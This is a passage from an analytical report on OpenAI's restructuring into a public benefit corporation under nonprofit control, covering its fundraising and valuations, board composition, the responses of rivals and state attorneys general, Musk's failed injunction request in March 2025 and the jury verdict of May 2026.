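| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $260 billion before the new money | In control, but due to lose it under the December plan |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | About $852 billion, as reported in May | Appoints the PBC's directors |
| November 2026 | $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | Appoints the PBC's directors |

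Counting SoftBank's December payment, OpenAI has secured more than $150 billion since the restructuring, over twenty times what it raised in October 2024.

The latest round has been harder to fill. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, OpenAI began the round in September hoping to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It later cut its target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time to commit. One financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest. The summary reports objections to the price and to OpenAI's need for cash, but none to the nonprofit's powers. This suggests that those powers were not a serious deterrent, although a secondhand summary is weak evidence of what investors did not say.

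OpenAI's terms and fundraising since 2025 refute the premise as stated. OpenAI has issued ordinary shares and raised far more than it had by December 2024, while the nonprofit kept the legal power to appoint every director. By 2026, OpenAI's business had improved and it was in a stronger position to insist on unusual terms. That cannot fully explain why investors accepted them, because SoftBank agreed to continued nonprofit control in May 2025, only five months after the plan.

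### A board that investors have little reason to fear

It is much less clear that investors would accept a nonprofit board that was likely to act against them. According to OpenAI's website, when the restructuring closed, every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter, the chair of its safety committee, also sat on the PBC's board. Because the nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors, those directors mostly controlled appointments to their own board.

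The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. By September 2026 OpenAI had not named one, according to Not For Private Gain. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer to be featured on OpenAI's website. Directors with these connections may still do their duty to the mission, but investors would have less reason to worry about them than about directors with no ties to the business.

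Not For Private Gain says in a note to its November 2025 statement that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, their power over appointments would chiefly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Nonprofit control would then work much like the extra votes that technology founders often keep, which investors have accepted many times.

Other terms make the nonprofit less threatening to investors than it was in 2023. Under the bylaws adopted in October 2025, dismissing the chief executive requires the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough, according to an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). The nonprofit could still replace the directors, but that is slower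 and more drastic.

Goto's remark that nothing had changed fits two explanations. SoftBank may have cared only about its claim on profits, in which case nonprofit control was never an obstacle to its investment. Or it may have thought the nonprofit would seldom use its power against investors, especially after staff and Microsoft forced Altman's return in 2023. The published condition mentions only the waterfall, which favours the first explanation. But the second remains possible, because SoftBank would have been unlikely to say publicly that it considered the nonprofit's control nominal.

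Kolter's committee requested two delays, and the investors who put in $11 billion in November 2026 could have known about them from his testimony. This is slight evidence that investors will tolerate some use of the nonprofit's power. Their tolerance would be tested far more if the board gave up a year's revenue from a new model.

Not for Private Gain quotes the old operating agreement, which put the mission ahead of profit in everything. The PBC's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security issues, so later funding does not show that investors would have bought ordinary shares in a company still bound by the old rule. Investors may well insist on directors who are allowed to consider their interests, but a PBC meets that demand even when the nonprofit chooses its board.

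OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, which should provide better evidence. Bracy, whose coalition of nonprofits and labour groups campaigned against the restructuring, says OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take public a company it controls. The coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose what could happen to shareholders when the people who choose the board must put a charitable mission before the share price. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N powers will survive the listing. If they do, public investors will have to decide how much less, if anything, to pay for shares in a company whose board they cannot elect. If OpenAI instead asks the nonprofit to give up those powers before the listing, its claim about what investors need will look stronger.

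## How rivals, officials, investors and the press first responded

Most of the best-known opposition to the restructuring came before OpenAI published the terms in its December 2024 post. Reuters reported the change in September, and over the next three months Elon Musk asked a federal court to stop it, Meta asked California to stop it, and two attorneys general began asking OpenAI about it.

| Date | Who | Action |
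|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Delaware's attorney general | Opens a review and writes to OpenAI |
| 29 November | Musk, Shivon Zilis and xAI | Ask a federal court to block the conversion |
| 6 December | California's attorney general | Asks OpenAI about its plans |
| 12 December | Meta | Urges California to stop the conversion |
| 17 December | Public Citizen | Asks both states to dissolve the nonprofit |
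| 27 December | OpenAI | Publishes the plan |
| 27 December | Encode | Asks to file a brief supporting Musk's request |
| 30 December | Delaware's attorney general | Tells the court about the review |
| 10 January 2025 | US Department of Justice | Gives the court its reading of antitrust law |
| Late January | California's attorney general | Confirms an ongoing investigation |

### Analysts, the press and online forums

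The most favourable early comments came from people who judged the plan on financial grounds. Gil Luria, the analyst who called the PBC's control of the business a "critical step" for fundraising, added that the move did not oblige the company to go public, according to Soni and colleagues. Soni and colleagues also noted that Anthropic had just raised $4 billion from Amazon and xAI about $6 billion from investors. Hays also accepted OpenAI's premise, writing that Altman had deliberately made the company "unusual" and that this was now making it harder to raise money.

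Ann Lipton, the law professor who doubted that anyone could enforce a PBC's duties, told Reuters that in practice controlling shareholders decide how closely such a company keeps to its mission. That makes Luria's remark less reassuring, because if investors needed the business freed from the nonprofit, they would also have a large say in how seriously it took the mission afterwards.

OpenAI's business partners do not seem to have been put off by the plan. In late January OpenAI appeared at the White House with President Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture to build data centres and energy infrastructure. This is not strong evidence of what the partners thought of the plan, since they might want to build data centres whatever OpenAI's legal form. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told CalMatters (2025) that Stargate was more evidence that the nonprofit's board had no "meaningful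 authority" over the business, but outsiders could not tell whether the board had weighed the venture carefully or merely let it happen.

Renbarger and Weber (2025), in *A Key Fight for 2025*, also remarked that the announcement came on 27 December, one of the quietest days in the business world. They took the timing and the post's "unusual language" as signs that the change would be far from routine. OpenAI may simply have wanted to publish its own account before the court hearing that Musk's lawyers had scheduled for 7 January and California's 8 January deadline for answers.

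Forum comments were harsher. In one discussion among people who follow AI safety, a contributor called OpenAI's post worthless and thought the directors should be ashamed of it. The contributor asked whether OpenAI would keep its Charter promise to assist a safer project, whether that promise had already been dead for years, and why Anthropic had not publicly made a similar one. The contributor also guessed that OpenAI did not have to remove the nonprofit from all oversight, and the restructuring OpenAI completed in 2025 supports that guess.

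### Musk's request for an injunction

On 29 November 2024, Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops someone from acting until a court has decided the case. The request was part of his second lawsuit over OpenAI's direction. He had filed the first in a California state court in February, withdrawn it in June on the eve of a hearing, and sued again in federal court in August, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Oakland judge postponed Musk suit against OpenAI* (2025). Toberoff & Associates' *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) lists the plaintiffs as Musk, his company xAI, and Zilis, who had served on OpenAI's board.

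They asked the court to forbid four things:

- agreements not to invest in OpenAI's competitors, such as xAI;
- overlaps between the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI, and any benefit from sensitive information gained through them;
- the conversion of OpenAI, Inc. to a for-profit enterprise, or the transfer of material assets;
- business between the nonprofit and any company in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

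Only the request about conversion and assets was aimed at the restructuring. The request about investors would have helped xAI raise money. The last request, read literally, might have stopped the nonprofit from dealing with its own for-profit, because Microsoft, a defendant, had a financial interest in that business.

Blocking the restructuring would also have helped xAI, since OpenAI risked having to repay its October investors if it missed their deadline. Musk's lawyers openly acknowledged the rivalry in a November filing quoted by the NZ Herald, accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of exploiting Musk's donations to build a monopoly "now specifically targeting xAI".

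OpenAI called the request "just another evidence-free effort to harass a competitor", according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*. It denied telling investors that they could not back xAI and pointed out that xAI had just raised nearly $6 billion. It also argued that the overlapping board members had left long ago and that Musk, who was no longer a director or officer, had no right to challenge how OpenAI was run.

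In December OpenAI published old messages to show that Musk had once favoured a for-profit OpenAI and had left after failing to get a majority stake and full control. The messages are relevant to Musk's sincerity and to what he expected when he donated, but they have little bearing on whether a charity may give up control of its business, since that does not depend on who complains.

The Department of Justice filed a statement on 10 January 2025 on behalf of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission. The agencies took no position on the facts and asked for no particular result, but their interpretation of the antitrust statutes seemed close to Musk's. The statement dealt with antitrust law, not with what a charity may do, so it did not show federal opposition to the restructuring.

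In the same month, Musk's side asked the attorneys general to require an auction, Business Standard reported. This is hard to reconcile with the request that no material assets be transferred while the case continued. OpenAI argued similarly in court after Musk's $97.4 billion bid in February, saying that he apparently objected to every transfer except one to himself.

### Meta's letter to California

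Meta wrote to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, two weeks before OpenAI published its plan. Meta was developing its own AI models and stood to gain from anything that slowed OpenAI's fundraising, but it based its argument on the example OpenAI would set. Meta argued that founders could use the tax advantages of a charity while the risks were greatest, then drop the charity once there was money to be made. Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI's for-profit conversion too* quotes its warning of a wave of startups that would be "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable". Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024) quotes its prediction of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley".

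The tax part of this argument is weaker than it sounds. Donors could deduct their gifts but received no shares, while those who invested from 2019 onwards bought an interest in a business and could not deduct the purchase. The two groups were mostly different people, and the donors gave far less than the investors put in. If the nonprofit also received full value for its stake, as OpenAI had promised, a founder who copied OpenAI would gain much less from starting as a charity.

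Rose Chan Loui told Piedmont Exedra that being a nonprofit gave OpenAI a "halo effect", which probably helped it recruit engineers and scientists who wanted to benefit humanity. This benefit is harder to repay, and a rival such as Meta, which had to recruit without it, could reasonably resent OpenAI's advantage.

### Delaware and California

In an October letter quoted by Axios, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, asked to review the terms of any deal "prior to its consummation", so that charitable assets would not pass to private interests "without due consideration". OpenAI replied that it looked forward to continuing the discussion.

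Three days after OpenAI published its plan, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings asked Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's case, for permission to file a brief, and the judge agreed. Jennings wrote that the transaction's legality depended on Delaware law. She said she was "actively reviewing" it and in "ongoing dialogue" with OpenAI. Her review would examine whether the deal would impair the charitable purposes of OpenAI's assets and whether the directors were meeting their duties. If she found the deal unlawful, she could ask for changes or seek an injunction in a Delaware court. She took no position on Musk's request.

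The brief probably still helped OpenAI. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, wrote that Delaware's close monitoring "should definitely undercut a judge's willingness" to block the transaction, according to Business Standard. A judge has less reason to intervene quickly when an official who can stop the deal is already examining it.

To prevent that conclusion, Musk's lawyers welcomed Delaware's investigation but argued that it came too late, that the state had already failed as a regulator and that it could not protect the plaintiffs' interests, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). They were right on the last point, because Jennings represents the charity's beneficiaries, and neither xAI nor a disappointed donor is one in any special sense. Musk's camp also distrusted Delaware because a judge there had rejected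 his $56 billion pay package.

Jennings did not need to seek an injunction, and in October 2025 she issued a "Statement of No Objection" to the revised terms. Delaware News' *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta for OpenAI's change of plan.

Bonta was more guarded. Musk had asked him for permission to sue on OpenAI's behalf, received no answer, and then named him as a party to the case. Bonta asked the court to dismiss him and does not seem to have taken a position on the substance, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a forum post by a pseudonymous author. His office continued the inquiry it had begun on 6 December. Weissman, who wanted the office to examine the price of control, told CalMatters that California was "a serious regulator of nonprofits"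 and would not let a spin-off of this size pass without careful review. In April 2025 the office declined to join Musk's lawsuit but continued to oversee the restructuring, according to Reuters in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

### The ruling of March 2025

A wildfire destroyed the office of Musk's law firm and delayed the court hearing by three weeks, to 4 February. Gonzalez Rogers refused all four requests on 4 March, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must normally show that he is likely to win, that he will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of fairness favours him, and that the injunction is in the public interest.

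Three of the requests clearly failed. xAI's main evidence of a boycott was three newspaper articles. It had no statement from an investor, and it had raised more than $11 billion. The two people whose roles linked Microsoft and OpenAI had given up those roles before the plaintiffs asked for an injunction. The request about business with related companies relied on a law against self-dealing that Musk and Zilis had no right to invoke, because neither was still a member of the nonprofit.

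Musk came closer to winning an injunction against the conversion. He had to show that his donations of more than $44 million had created a charitable trust, which would legally bind OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he gave it for. He had no contract or gift document, only emails and social media posts. In September 2017 he had threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman had replied that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". OpenAI countered with evidence that Musk had himself considered turning it into a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's chances "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

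The judge offered an earlier trial on the question in autumn 2025 because she thought the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028. She also wrote that if a trust existed, preventing a breach of it would be in the public interest.

Commentators disagreed about how encouraging Gonzalez Rogers's ruling was for OpenAI's critics. The journalist Garrison Lovely thought she was uncertain only about Musk's standing, which is the right to bring a claim, and had signalled that the claim might succeed if an attorney general brought it. *A different take*, written by a non-lawyer, disputes this. It cites a footnote in which she found Musk's standing sufficient for the purposes of the motion. She doubted whether a trust existed at all, and most of her remarks about the public interest apply only if it did.

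The footnote shows that the forum author is right about standing. But the author reads one passage as more conditional than it is. Gonzalez Rogers agreed that "significant and irreparable harm" occurs when the public's money funds a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. That claim resembles Meta's tax argument and has the same weakness. Chan Loui, who otherwise found the ruling encouraging, said this part did not really make sense to her.

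Lovely was still right that the attorneys general were in a stronger position than Musk. They did not have to prove that a few emails had created a trust, because OpenAI's certificate of incorporation already dedicated its assets to charity. Musk's even chance of success is therefore a poor guide to the chances of a claim by Jennings or Bonta.

Musk asked for an injunction a month before OpenAI published its terms. He wanted to stop the nonprofit from becoming a for-profit, which the December 2024 plan did not propose, and to stop transfers of material assets held by the nonprofit's subsidiaries. An injunction against those transfers might well have blocked the plan.

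### The verdict of May 2026

The trial took place in the spring of 2026, after OpenAI had completed its restructuring on different terms. Musk sought up to $150 billion for the nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman, and the dismantling of the for-profit. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had donated without conditions and so had no trust to enforce, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

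On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the finding the same day and said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it. The time limit was three years, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors answered only questions about timing on the verdict form and did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

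The verdict did not decide whether the December 2024 plan was lawful. Under the three-year limit, Musk's 2024 suit was too late only if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong by 2021, which suggests the verdict concerned the capped-profit company and Microsoft's early investments. OpenAI published the plan after Musk sued, so the limit could not have expired for a challenge to it.

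Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. If he wins, the courts may have to decide whether OpenAI misused his donations, but they would have little reason to rule on terms OpenAI never carried out.
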